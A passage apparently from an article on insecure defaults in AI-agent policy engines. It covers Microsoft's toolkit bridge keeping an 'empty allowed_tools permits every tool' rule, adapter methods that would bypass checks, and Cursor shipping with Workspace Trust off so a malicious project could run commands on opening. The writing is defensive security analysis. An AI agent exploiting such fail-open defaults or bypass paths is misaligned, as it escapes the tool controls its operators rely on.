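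Microsoft also built a bridge that translates existing users' old policy settings for ACS. According to the toolkit's page for the bridge, it deliberately preserves the old meaning of some settings that have a different meaning in ACS, including the rule that an empty `allowed_tools` list permits every tool. A team could therefore move to ACS, which Microsoft advertises as fail closed, and keep one of its old permissive defaults.

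The bridge does make two things safer. If a team's old rules exist but no point in the manifest uses them, the software stops instead of continuing without them. A subfolder also can't cancel a root deny rule by allowing some of the same actions. The May draft protected such a rule only from a subfolder rule with the same name.

Users have to change their programs to adopt the replacement. The ACS adapter for LangChain supports one asynchronous method and blocks the ordinary, batch and streaming ones, because calls through those would bypass the checks. The adapter for OpenAI's agent runner blocks two alternative methods for the same reason. Blocking these methods is the right choice for security, but a team whose product streams its answers may have to write its own adapter or stay on the old engine.

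Microsoft hadn't withdrawn the older documents by June 2026. The menu of its documentation site still listed ADRs 0001 to 0025, and its "Specifications" heading still included the old engine's specification but not ACS, which was listed under packages and tutorials. A programmer who looked under "Specifications" to learn how to write an engine would have found the document that requires the allow default.

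Keeping the old specification online makes sense because ACS was still a preview and users of version 4 need an accurate description of their software. A notice at the top would keep it just as useful to them and would warn everybody else. The new documents also contain outdated information. The toolkit's version of ACS replaced a feature called effects with transforms, but the page for the Python kit still describes effects as a way to redact a response.

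### When maintainers decline

Sometimes maintainers decide that a reported default is correct. In September 2025, Oasis Security reported that the AI code editor Cursor came with Workspace Trust switched off. This feature, inherited from Visual Studio Code, restricts what a project can do until the user marks it as trusted. With it off, a malicious project could run commands on the user's computer as soon as somebody opened its folder.

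Cursor's developers kept Workspace Trust off by default. They explained that it also disables the AI features people use Cursor for, and advised users to switch it on before opening a project they had doubts about. Their objection to changing the default is reasonable up to a point, because users tend to switch off a protection that makes a product useless.

But that objection applies only to that switch. The danger came from tasks that start automatically when a folder opens, and Visual Studio Code has a separate setting for those. Cursor could have blocked automatic tasks by default without affecting the AI features. The advice also depends on users recognising a suspicious project before they open it, which is difficult if the attacker has made it look ordinary.

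A policy engine could allow unlisted tools that only read data and require a person's approval for those that delete records or spend money. Maintainers might object that an agent is useless if it can't use any tools, and this compromise would address that. Somebody would have to classify each new tool, and the engine would have to treat unclassified tools as dangerous, which ai-tool-guard, for example, doesn't do.
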